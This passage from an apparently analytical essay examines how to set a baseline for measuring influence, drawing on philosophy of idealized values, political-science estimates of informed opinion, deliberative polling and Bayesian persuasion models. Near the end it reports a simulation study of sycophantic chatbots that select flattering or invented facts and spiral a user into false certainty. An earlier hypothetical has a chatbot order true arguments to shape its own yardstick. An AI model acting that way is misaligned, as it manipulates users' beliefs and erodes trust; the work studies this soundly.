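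Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable. As crazy88 and the co-author list his objections, the first is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she would have a series of fully informed advisers, one for each moment of her life, whose advice might conflict. He then considers a single adviser who lives one life, forgets it, lives another, and recovers all the memories at the end. Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the final self would judge every life from her own particular perspective. The process might also drive her mad. Even if it did not, she might see an ordinary life the way people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and decide that the person she advises would be better off dead.

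In reply, crazy88 and the co-author distinguish a definition of value from a technique for estimating it. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a technique can be useful and still make mistakes. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade with one another. This parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, avoids the amnesia and replaces the series of conflicting advisers. They admit that somebody would have to choose its members carefully, since a random selection might be mostly insane.

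*Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer gwern, reconstructs Sobel's argument step by step and locates its weak point in the premise that the judge of lives must never err. No moral system could meet that standard, so the argument would refute all of them. This is a good reply for someone who wants a usable measure. Working out Ana's view on a local tax also doesn't require a perfect forecast of every possible life. Sobel's problem is more serious for influences on large and formative wants, such as wanting to have children or join a religious order, because living one option changes the person who would compare them.

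### The same two arguments in a different order

Suppose Ana has no view on the tax yet and will hear two sound arguments about it. One is that the tax would pay to repair the school roof before winter. The other is that it would take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. The school argument alone would move her to 95, and the burden argument alone would move her to 20. The argument she hears first counts double because it shapes how she understands the question.

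If she hears about the school first, she settles at (2 × 95 + 20) / 3 = 70. She sees the tax as a matter of what the town owes its children, and the burden on the poor as a reason for rebates. If she hears about the burden first, she settles at (95 + 2 × 20) / 3 = 45. She sees the tax as a question of who pays, and the roof as a reason to find a fairer way to raise the money. She has the same information in both cases and makes no factual mistake in either.

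The order of the arguments matters here because they change how Ana weighs her values. If they were only evidence about a matter of fact, and she updated by the rules of probability, their order would make no difference. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, thinks that much of real life works this way. In his example, someone falls in love with a woman who admires the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. Eventually learning everything might not undo the effects of such a path. Yudkowsky also expects that different starting definitions of volition could lead to different end points, each best by its own criterion, and he is willing to accept any of these so long as the outcome is a nice place to live.

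A measure of harm can give opposite results depending on which of the two end points it uses. In this table, a plus means the influence left the person farther from the ideal. Ben is a neighbour who would have been at 85 without the chatbot.

| Influence | Harm if the ideal is 70 | Harm if the ideal is 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana moves from 58 to 60 | −2 | +2 |
| Ana moves from 58 to 90 | +8 | +32 |
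| Ana moves from 58 to 25 | +33 | +7 |
| Ben moves from 85 to 75 | −10 | −10 |

The chatbot's actual effect on Ana, in the first row, was good for her by one ideal and bad by the other. The same is true of any move that begins and ends between 45 and 70, because a step towards one end point is a step away from the other. Ben begins and ends above both end points, so the order of the arguments does not matter for him. Ana begins at 58, so the two ideals agree that the influence was harmful only if she ends above 82 or below 32, and no influence on her can be good by both.

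One response is to average the end points. Sobel mentions that testers who want to learn a person's favourite ice cream vary the order of the flavours, so that a lingering taste does not favour one of them. If we simulated many Anas and half of them heard the school argument first, their average would be 57.5, and the chatbot would have moved the actual Ana two points away from it. But the average depends on what share hears each argument first, and nothing about Ana makes an equal split the right one. The average may also be a view that no simulated Ana holds.

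Someone also has to decide which argument comes first. If the chatbot decides, it can start with the school, tell Ana only true things, and then correctly say that 70 is her view after hearing everything. The chatbot has then helped set the yardstick for its own influence.

### Why idealize?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what justifies moving from actual to idealized wants. He compares the move to replacing a watch's flat battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect. On a full-information theory, a person's informed wants determine what is good for her rather than track it, so the theorist cannot give the ordinary reason for improving the conditions. Enoch suspects that theorists start from actual wants and add the improvements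 to avoid embarrassing results.

The same suspicion applies to measurement. Suppose a researcher tries several sets of ideal conditions, keeps the one that puts Ana at 70, and then reports that the chatbot helped Ana. The researcher has measured the chatbot against her own opinion of the tax. Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, thought that nobody can choose among the possible idealizations without looking at their results.

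Sobel defends idealization by comparing it to ice cream testing. Testers have tasters clean their palates between flavours and make sure they are equally hungry, so that they respond to each flavour as it is. The testers can do this without knowing or caring which flavour will win. Similarly, he argues, a want that depends on a false picture of something is not really a want for that thing, and full information corrects the picture. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch does not accept this defence.

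Sobel does give a good reason for supplying facts. If Ana opposes the tax because she overestimates what it would cost her household, she is opposing a more expensive tax than the one proposed. His reason does much less to justify the other usual additions, such as empathy, calm or more consistent principles. No forecast of life under the tax would settle how Ana should weigh a dry classroom against a poor household's budget, and the difference between 70 and 45 comes from that weighing.

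Enoch also allowed an exception, in which a theorist justifies idealizing by openly proposing to revise how people talk about value instead of claiming to describe it. A researcher building a measure can likewise declare that, for the purposes of a study, harm means movement away from a stated kind of informed view. She then has to defend that definition, but she isn't presenting it as a discovery.

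### Who sets the conditions

The philosopher Carlsmith's best guess about value is a view much like these theories, but it troubles him. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is light bouncing among tiny machines in patterns he cannot understand, and it warns him that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether this being has seen something precious or has simply become an alien. By hypothesis, he would agree with it if he went through the same process, but he would also agree with the result of many kinds of brainwashing.

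A less exotic case is a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and that she would then see it as a revelation. Whether ideal reflection makes her an egoist depends on whether it includes the novel. Carlsmith considers ruling out any persuasion that would have worked whatever its content, like a pattern of pixels that could convince people of anything. The novel passes this test because it persuades through what it says. Attachment to one's home town arguably fails, since a child would have become attached to a different town just as easily.

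If the facts do not settle which procedure to use, perhaps the person's own standards do. Yudkowsky takes this approach when he asks for a volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But people's standards of reflection conflict, just as their other wants do. Using those standards as they stand also leaves no room to criticize them, although a person who found that her favourite method of reflection would make her give up something she cherished might reasonably blame the method. Some people would choose to stop inquiring early and lock in a mistake. And the sect that instilled a dread of outsiders may also have taught its members that doubt is a temptation, in which case their own standards would protect that dread.

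Using the standards people would have after reflecting does not help, because we would still have to decide how they should reflect. Carlsmith notes that a procedure can easily lead people to approve of it. Someone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could also make him think of the brainwashing as enlightenment. He also finds no natural place to stop checking, and wonders why ten copies of him should think for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies for a billion years.

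Carlsmith concludes that a person has to choose which of her hypothetical selves to listen to, and that none of them has authority over her until she does. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might be a villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. On this view, the distance to an ideal measures harm only for someone who accepts the ideal. A researcher could ask Ana whether she does, but she would be answering after the month with the chatbot, which may have influenced her answer.

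### What a measure can still report

Some verdicts hold whichever end point of reflection is used. Carlsmith is confident that none of the idealized selves he finds remotely plausible would spend its resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him whichever of them he trusted. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that when well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, the lives are incomparable. For influence, this means reporting a range, such as +8 to +32 for the chatbot that took Ana to 90, and giving a verdict only when the entire range is positive or negative. The range for her actual month, −2 to +2, then means that reflection does not settle whether the chatbot did her any good.

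Yudkowsky's asymmetry between preventing and promoting offers a rule for acting on such ranges. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's remote future selves will attach great value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying cheesecake but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. Similarly, a regulator could restrict an influence when nearly every plausible end point counts it as harmful, and set a much higher bar for letting a company push people towards their supposed ideals. The regulator would still have to decide which end points are plausible. Counting more of them as plausible makes the verdict harder to rig but leaves more cases undecided.

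Idealizing people less reduces the disagreement at its source. Sobel points out that Bernard Williams, in his theory of reasons for action, required only that a person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required only an accurate imagination. Gwern's post quotes Mark Murphy, who thinks a theory with a more modest information condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's objections. Yudkowsky's proposal is ambitious, but he would hold ordinary people to a similar limit. He thinks someone helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in others' lives.

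A modest yardstick leaves in place most of the influences that shaped the person. Correcting Ana's figure for the cost of the tax does not change what her parents and newspapers taught her to care about. With the same kind of correction, residents of Gary would have learned what the smoke did to their lungs but would still have had no safer way to earn a living. As a theorist removes more of these influences, the result depends more on the theorist.

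A researcher who accepts the modest standard can judge a small influence without knowing that Ana's ideal is exactly 70. For her move from 58 to 60, every ideal at 60 or above gives −2, and every ideal at 58 or below gives +2. The researcher therefore only has to know whether the facts would put Ana higher or lower than she is now. The researcher could get evidence by telling similar people what the tax really costs and asking them again. Political scientists have tried to make similar estimates of the effect of information on whole electorates.

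## Estimating what voters would think if they knew more

Political scientists have two ways of estimating what an electorate would think if it knew more. They can look at how people of similar background who already know a lot about politics vote, or they can bring ordinary voters together, inform them and ask for their opinions again. Such estimates are needed to test claims about whether voters' ignorance matters. According to *Considered Opinions*, a work on deliberative polling in Britain, some scholars claim that most people use shortcuts to reach the views they would hold if they were well informed. Others make the weaker claim that many people go wrong but their errors cancel out across the electorate.

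### Raising the score and keeping the person

Larry Bartels's "Uninformed Votes" (1996) estimates how Americans would have voted in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. Bartels used surveys in which interviewers rated each respondent's knowledge of politics on five levels, and he converted the ratings to scores from 0.05 to 0.95. His model estimates how social and demographic traits affect the vote of a fully informed person, and separately how they affect the vote of a wholly uninformed one. For a voter who scores 0.8, it gives the first set of effects 80 percent of the weight and the second set 20 percent. To estimate how she would have voted if fully informed, Bartels kept her traits the same and set her score to 1. Political scientists call such estimates *enlightened preferences*.

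Here is the arithmetic in simplified form for Ana's town, with invented numbers. Half the voters are renters like Ana and half are homeowners. Nearly everyone scores 0.2, but a few people in each group score 0.8.

| Group | Vote for the tax at a score of 0.2 | At 0.8 | Estimate at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 45% | 57% | 61% |
| Homeowners | 62% | 44% | 38% |

Renters' support rises by 2 points for every 0.1 on the knowledge scale, and homeowners' support falls by 3, which gives the last column. At a score of 0.2, the tax passes with 53.5 percent. If everyone were fully informed, it would get 49.5 percent and fail. Renters are 16 points below their informed baseline and homeowners are 24 points above theirs, so the average individual deviation is 20 points. Support in the town as a whole is only 4 points above its informed baseline because the two groups' deviations partly cancel. Bartels's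 model does this for many traits at once and uses a curve instead of a straight line, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 100 percent.

In the real elections, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points on average from the estimate for a fully informed voter. Much of this difference cancelled out across voters, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels puts the average gap in the popular vote at three points, enough to swing a close election. He reports that actual choices fell about halfway between the fully informed estimate and what coin flips would have produced.

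These figures do not show what influenced the voters, or who did. Incumbents may gain because people hesitate to vote for a stranger, or because incumbents have more money for advertising. To attribute part of the five points to a campaign, a researcher would also need a no-interaction baseline.

Richard Lau and David Redlawsk studied the same elections with a less demanding standard. They took each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and opinion of the candidates' performance as given, and asked whether the vote matched them. It did for about 70 percent of voters. By this standard, a voter who opposes a tax because she is wrong about its cost still votes correctly when she votes against it.

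### What comes with knowledge

Bartels's method assumes that uninformed people, if they knew more, would think like informed people of the same background. But two renters of the same age and income can differ in ways the survey does not record. One may follow politics because she grew up among union activists, and her vote may depend more on that upbringing than on what she knows about politics.

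*Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus, 2003) applied a similar method to policy opinions, measuring knowledge with a factual test instead of the interviewer's rating. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) summarizes the results. Individual opinions moved by 12.8 points on average and collective opinion by 6.5. The simulated public was less conservative than the actual public on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the limits of government.

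Althaus held constant a long list of traits, including education, income, religion and party loyalty. Ahlstrom-Vij defends this choice on the grounds that a model that held nothing constant would shift everybody by the same amount and reveal little about any one person, while one that held people's attitudes constant would leave nothing for information to change. He does not hold authoritarian dispositions constant, although they predict political views well, because learning about politics early in life may affect whether they develop. This is reasonable, but it also applies to party loyalty, since someone who had learned more when young might have joined another party. Deciding which traits to hold constant means answering Benton's question to Lukes about which influences to remove, and the data do not determine the answer.

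Ahlstrom-Vij's example is Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He used a 2017 survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions. When he modelled everyone as having full marks, support for remaining rose from 49.4 to 54.5 percent. He proposes that a country could let everybody vote and then use the modelled result to decide.

Six questions cannot cover everything that matters for such a vote. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that people who can name foreign leaders usually know a lot more about politics. This is probably true, but it makes the simulation harder to interpret. Raising a voter's score from two to six gives her the views of people who know those answers, including the effects of whatever friends, habits and interests led them to learn so much, so it does not estimate the effect of teaching her four answers.

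A good statistical fit does little to remove the doubt. In such models of the presidential elections from 1992 to 2008, adding the number of adults in a respondent's household instead of political knowledge also improved the fit, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of the five elections.

People who know more about politics can also hold distorted beliefs. Bartels notes that in a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. He adds that such errors are often most common among people who are generally well informed. A model that copies the views of well-informed people therefore also copies their partisan errors.

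In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon tried to get closer to cause and effect by using surveys that interviewed the same people more than once. He compared voters who became better informed during a campaign with initially similar voters who did not. In the United States, the two groups' voting intentions differed in September but not by election day. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference lasted until the vote.

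Sekhon's comparison is a better guide to the effects of learning than a comparison of people who have always differed in knowledge. But it covers only a few months, while Bartels compared people whose knowledge may have diverged over decades, so both could be right. Sekhon doesn't conclude that American voters choose as they would if perfectly informed, because well-informed and poorly informed voters can share the same mistakes.

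He also objects to estimating how an informed electorate would vote. A researcher can ask how one voter, Jane, would have voted had she known more, because somebody like Jane did learn more. But if everyone had known more, the candidates, the news media and the advertisers would have behaved differently. Bartels's three points combine many separate estimates for individual voters like Jane, so they do not forecast an election in which everybody was informed. One person leaving TikTok differs from a national ban in the same way.

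### Informing a sample

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed *deliberative polling*, which informs people instead of simulating what they would think if informed. Researchers poll a random sample, give its members balanced briefing papers, put them in moderated small groups, let them question experts, and poll them again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had time and a good opportunity to consider an issue.

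NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters for a poll called America in One Room, held over a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the voters discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. All but three finished. A control group of 844 people from the same national panel answered the same questions without the briefing or discussions.

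Some opinions changed a lot over the weekend. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, while Democratic opposition to the idea rose from 58 to 75 percent. Republican support for DACA, which protects people brought into the country illegally as children, rose from 36 to 61 percent. Other opinions hardly changed, including Republicans' hostility to the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy. The control group changed very little on any of these issues, so news events that month do not explain the large shifts.

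The control group is the baseline for measuring the effect of the deliberation weekend. When researchers use the poll to judge the state of public opinion, the deliberators become the baseline for everyone who stayed at home. If 65 percent of Republicans want fewer refugees and 34 percent would after deliberation, the 31-point gap measures how far ordinary Republican opinion is from considered Republican opinion. This interpretation assumes that the weekend informed people without steering them.

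Without a control group, even the weekend's effect is uncertain. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* reports that support for defending Taiwan militarily against a Chinese invasion rose from 35 to 69 percent among 175 voters, but it gives only before-and-after figures. The weekend is the most likely cause of so large a change. The paper says the method reveals "an authentic will of the people", but "authentic" is the organizers' judgment. It may be equally true that most participants had given little thought to Taiwan and took their view from what they heard that weekend.

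Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab did use control groups in October 2025 for a poll on regulating AI systems that make decisions about people, for example in work, health care and housing. The proposals came from a Colorado state law. According to *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States deliberated, with a control group of 273, and 52 people from Colorado deliberated, with a control group of 67. On a subject this new, the briefing may supply much of what participants know, which would give the people who write it more influence over the result.

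### Briefings, experts and moderators

The organizers take several precautions. In Dallas, experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee vetted the papers, and fact checkers answered questions from the groups. Moderators were told not to hint at their own opinions, and participants gave their final answers in confidential questionnaires. More than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

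This last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often fail to notice persuasion, as apparently happened in the chatbot experiment on moral judgments. Vetting also cannot remove every choice. Someone had to select 47 proposals, mostly from presidential candidates and other policy makers, which left out options that neither party was discussing. Someone also had to decide which argument came first, which for Ana made the difference between 70 and 45. Organizers could check for the effect of order by giving different small groups the arguments in a different order.

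Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls that separated the effects of information and discussion, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Much of the change therefore comes from participants influencing one another in discussion, which Brandt would have distrusted and Yudkowsky might have welcomed.

A common worry is that better-educated participants dominate the discussion and the others adopt their views. The organizers answer that moderators encourage equal participation and that confidential answers reduce the pressure to conform. But people who answer in private may still have heard mostly from the better-educated members of their group. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports that later surveys found the largest effects on voting intentions among people without college degrees, especially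 political moderates. The paper treats this as a possible sign that they learned from the discussion, but the same pattern would appear if they had deferred to the others. Because the organizers assign people to small groups at random, the graduates lean left in some groups and right in others. If the remaining members regularly moved towards the views of their own group's graduates, that would be evidence of domination.

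### After the weekend

The organizers reported on PolicyEd, an educational website, that participants had mostly returned to their earlier policy views and feelings about the parties a year later. In a later poll on voting rules, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 percent but had fallen to 38 percent three months afterwards.

Fishkin and his colleagues reply that a consultation is meant to capture what people think while the arguments are fresh. Some reversion is to be expected once participants go home to their usual friends and news sources. They also found one large difference that lasted. Just before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The organizers attribute this to a civic awakening, since participants followed the campaign more closely and learned more about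 politics over the following year. Participants' shift to the right on the economy is evidence against the suspicion that the briefings were slanted, though they shifted to the left in the other four areas.

The return to earlier views has two possible explanations. The weekend may have reduced the influence of one-sided sources, which then influenced people again afterward, or the weekend may itself have been an unusual influence, and people returned to their own opinions once it ended. Both explanations predict the same survey answers, so longer follow-ups will not decide between them. Using the deliberators as a baseline assumes the first explanation.

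### Agreement between the methods

Althaus doubted that a weekend could make anyone fully informed, because informed people also have habits of thought and background knowledge that take much longer to acquire. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, still got broadly similar estimates from applying the two methods to the same respondents. Knowledge strongly affected individual opinions, and most of the effect cancelled out in the total, but substantial collective shifts remained on a significant minority of issues.

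This is the best evidence that the estimates are not just a product of one technique. The methods could still share a bias, since both rely on what established institutions regard as political information. A civics test in Gary in 1950 would probably not have included a question about what smoke does to the lungs, and a balanced panel on smoke would probably have included someone from U.S. Steel.

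Each method measures opinion under one specified procedure. One estimates what people would think if they got full marks on a particular test, with particular traits held constant, and the other records what they think after a weekend with particular papers, experts and moderators. Ideal reflection has no specified procedure, so its results are hard to dispute. The procedures for these two methods are public. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, for example, publishes the Dallas briefing materials on its *America in One Room* project page, so anyone who thinks the immigration papers were slanted can write others and repeat the poll. If Republican support for admitting fewer refugees came out at 34 percent with the original papers and 50 percent with the new ones, the change of briefing would have moved the baseline by 16 points.

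## The prior as the baseline: Bayesian persuasion

Economists who study persuasion usually measure it from what a person believed just before the message arrived. They write that belief as a probability, called the prior, and call the belief after the message the posterior. The prior is the starting-point baseline expressed as a number, and finding it does not require briefing a sample of voters. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the model that most of this work uses. A sender designs an inquiry. A receiver sees the evidence it produces, updates her belief by Bayes' rule (the correct way to revise a probability given evidence), and then acts. She knows what the sender wants, and he cannot lie to her about what the inquiry found.

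### The prosecutor and the judge

A judge has to convict or acquit a defendant. She considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both start with a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor must by law report everything his investigation finds, but he decides which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert.

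Imagine 100 such defendants, 30 of them guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) start from that thorough investigation and modify it to suit the prosecutor. It leaves the judge certain of guilt whenever she convicts, although she would convict on much less. The prosecutor can therefore order a cruder investigation, one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees a result that points to guilt, Bayes' rule gives

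0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

and she convicts. If the investigation swept in one more innocent defendant, her belief would fall below 0.5 and she would acquit all of them. The other result comes only from innocent defendants, so it takes her belief to 0. She ends up convicting 60 people out of 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation as he did.

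The prosecutor can persuade the judge only because he must report honestly. If he could claim anything, the judge would ignore him and acquit everybody, according to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024). Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating would get a Bayesian judge to convict more than 60 percent of defendants. They think the assumption of honest reporting is roughly right for drug trials, whose designs researchers must register in advance, and for tobacco companies that commission outside studies. Such a company may find it hard to suppress a result, but it can choose a study too imprecise to find much.

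### Sixty points or thirty

The table compares the three investigations.

| Investigation | Convictions | Judge's average belief in guilt | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3 | 70% |
| Thorough | 30% | 0.3 | 100% |
| Chosen by the prosecutor | 60% | 0.3 | 70% |

Kamenica and Gentzkow measure the prosecutor's gain relative to what the judge would do on her prior alone, which they call her default action. By that baseline, he raises the conviction rate by 60 percentage points, and half of the additional defendants convicted are guilty. Compared with the thorough investigation, which resembles the full-information ideal, he raises the rate by 30 points, and all of the additional defendants convicted are innocent.

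The average belief is the same in every row. After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge's posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. For any evidence, the possible posteriors must average to the prior, because a Bayesian who expected to be more convinced tomorrow would already be more convinced today. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on the sender, who can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior. The prosecutor benefits because the judge's verdict switches from acquittal to conviction at 0.5 instead of changing gradually with her belief. He loses nothing in the cases that end at 0, since she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

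A researcher who surveyed the judge before and after many trials and compared her average belief in guilt would therefore report no influence. The average changes only when the researcher analyzes guilty and innocent defendants separately. For innocent defendants, it falls from 0.30 to about 0.21, because the judge's belief drops to 0 for 40 of the 70 and rises to 0.5 for the other 30. Her average belief about innocent defendants is now closer to the truth, but she convicts 43 percent of them instead of none.

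### How far beliefs move

Squaring or otherwise transforming each change before averaging keeps the ups and downs from cancelling. One common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a prior q and a posterior p it is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the unit is the bit. A move from 0.3 to 0 comes to 0.51 bits and a move from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.13 bits. The prosecutor's investigation therefore moves the judge by 0.4 × 0.51 + 0.6 × 0.13, or about 0.28 bits on average. The thorough investigation moves her by 0.88 bits.

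Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give a criterion for choosing a formula like this one. They call a measure valid if it equals the value of the news to someone facing some decision, and they prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions. News that leaves a belief unchanged must count as zero, news must never count as less than zero, and the total for two pieces of news must be the same on average whichever arrives first.

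Plain distance, the most obvious measure, fails because it counts the same facts as more information when they come in instalments. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use the example of someone who wants to know whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Her prior is 0.25. If she watches one toss at a time, her belief moves by 0.5 in total on average. If she hears both results together, it moves by 0.375 on average. The average squared distance is 0.1875 either way, and the average Kullback-Leibler divergence is also the same in both cases.

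There are many valid measures, and they can give very different figures for the same evidence. Frankel and Kamenica show that in a choice between two options, such as the judge's, news is worth something only if it moves the belief past the point where the better option changes. The prosecutor's evidence moves her belief either down to 0 or up to exactly that point, 0.5, but never past it. Measured by her own decision, the evidence is worth nothing, which is why 70 percent of her verdicts are correct with or without it.

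None of these measures can serve as a measure of manipulation. The thorough investigation reveals everything the prosecutor's does and more, so it scores at least as high on every valid measure. A slanted signal can also score the same as an honest one. Suppose an honest detective solves 32 percent of cases completely and learns nothing in the rest. She supplies about 0.28 bits on average, the same as the prosecutor, but the judge convicts about 10 defendants in 100, all of them guilty, compared with 60 in 100 under the prosecutor's investigation.

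### Whose prior

The model takes the prior as given. A real judge might have formed her prior of 0.3 from past cases, colleagues or newspapers, and where it came from affects how much influence the prosecutor appears to have. For priors below 0.5, the highest conviction rate he can reach is twice the prior. If lurid reporting had raised the judge's belief from 0.2 to 0.3 before the trial, that maximum would have risen from 40 to 60 percent. Measuring from the prior would credit him with all 60 points, although 20 of them resulted from the reporting.

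Alonso and Câmara (2016) study senders and receivers who start from different priors. Suppose the judge still puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, but the prosecutor believes that 60 percent of defendants are guilty. They agree on what she will think after each result but disagree about how often each result will occur. She expects his investigation to point to guilt in 60 percent of cases and leave her average belief at 0.3. He expects it to point to guilt in 77 percent of cases and raise her average belief to 0.39. The rule that the average belief stays the same holds only when the average is calculated with the receiver's own prior. If the prosecutor is right about the 60 percent, he could raise her average belief to 0.6 just by ordering the thorough investigation. A researcher comparing averages would then attribute the 30-point increase to his influence, even though he had only given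 her accurate information.

Often the sender does not know the prior. If the prosecutor plans for 0.3 and the judge actually starts at 0.25, a result that points to guilt raises her belief in guilt only to 0.44. She then acquits every defendant, and he would have done better to tell her everything. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the sender watches how other people acted, works out which priors could explain their behaviour, and plans for the lowest. A prosecutor who feared that the prior was 0.25 would therefore mislead the judge less often, with his investigation pointing to guilt for only one innocent defendant in three. He would convict 53 percent of defendants if the prior turned out to be 0.3.

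Piotr Dworczak and Alessandro Pavan (2022) study a sender who doesn't know what else the receiver may find out and who considers only the plans that do best in the worst case. For the prosecutor, that leaves only the thorough investigation. If he brings the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5, the slightest further sign of innocence will make her acquit, but if she knows the truth, nothing she learns later will change her mind.

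### When the posterior becomes the next prior

Bayes' rule works in steps, with each posterior serving as the prior for the next update. This is harmless for the person updating, but anyone who measures influence from the current prior will miss the earlier influence that shaped it.

If a researcher starts measuring only after the judge has seen the 60 results that pointed to guilt, the judge's prior for those defendants is already 0.5 and her default action is to convict. If a defence lawyer then reveals the whole truth, convictions among the 60 fall to 30. Measured from this baseline, the lawyer's influence is 50 percentage points and the prosecutor's is zero, although the lawyer only undid the prosecutor's work. Similarly, a study of a recommender system that uses a user's starting tastes as the baseline can miss the influence of earlier recommendations.

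Influence can also keep a belief from changing. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, summarize a model by the economist Jeffrey Ely (2017) in which the truth changes over time. Suppose a customer will leave her phone company once she thinks it at least 50 percent likely that a better rival has opened. Only the company knows whether one has, and she grows more suspicious each month. The company's best plan is to say nothing until she is about to leave, then tell her about the rival, if there is one, at random moments, timed so that another month without news leaves her exactly as suspicious as before. If the baseline is each month's prior, a month without news has no influence. But without the company's plan, her suspicion would have kept rising and she would have left, an effect that only the natural-drift baseline captures.

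Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* by comparing whole conversations. They simulate a user who starts out giving a claim a 0.5 probability of being true. In each round she states an opinion, the chatbot reports a fact, and she updates by Bayes' rule, believing that the chatbot picks its facts impartially. In some rounds it instead picks the fact that most supports the opinion she just stated, which AI researchers call sycophancy. One fact moves her only from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4, but twelve more facts on one side than on the other take her past 0.99.

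The claim is true, and Chandra and colleagues count how often she becomes 99 percent sure within 100 rounds that it is false. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, but it happens in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations with one that always flatters and may invent facts. A chatbot that flatters in only a tenth of its replies and never says anything false still raises the rate significantly. Warning the user helps, but not completely, and a warned user is more at risk from a flatterer who sticks to true facts than from one who invents them, probably because selection is harder to detect. These simulations of an ideal reasoner don't estimate the rate for real users. They do show that small, individually reasonable steps can add up to a large effect, which a researcher can find only by measuring the change from the start of the conversation and comparing it with the change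 an impartial source would have produced.

### A test that needs no outside baseline

Augenblick and Rabin found a way to check how a person updates her beliefs without knowing what she should have believed. They measure her uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability she gives a claim, so uncertainty is highest at 0.5 and zero when she is certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives. People who keep changing their minds without growing surer, or who become sure with very little movement, are probably not updating correctly.

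The judge passes the test because her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. Her expected movement is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.036 + 0.024 = 0.06. Her uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Afterwards it is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.25 with probability 0.6, which averages 0.15, so it falls by 0.06 on average.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who had repeatedly estimated the chances of nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 percent more than their growing certainty justified. On the betting exchange Betfair, the movement in prices was close to equal to the fall in uncertainty. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found a much larger gap in a national survey of American workers' wage expectations, where movement was 518 percent of the fall in uncertainty. Errors in survey answers can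 inflate the statistic, but in Brown and Chan's simulations measurement error alone was unlikely to produce a gap that size.

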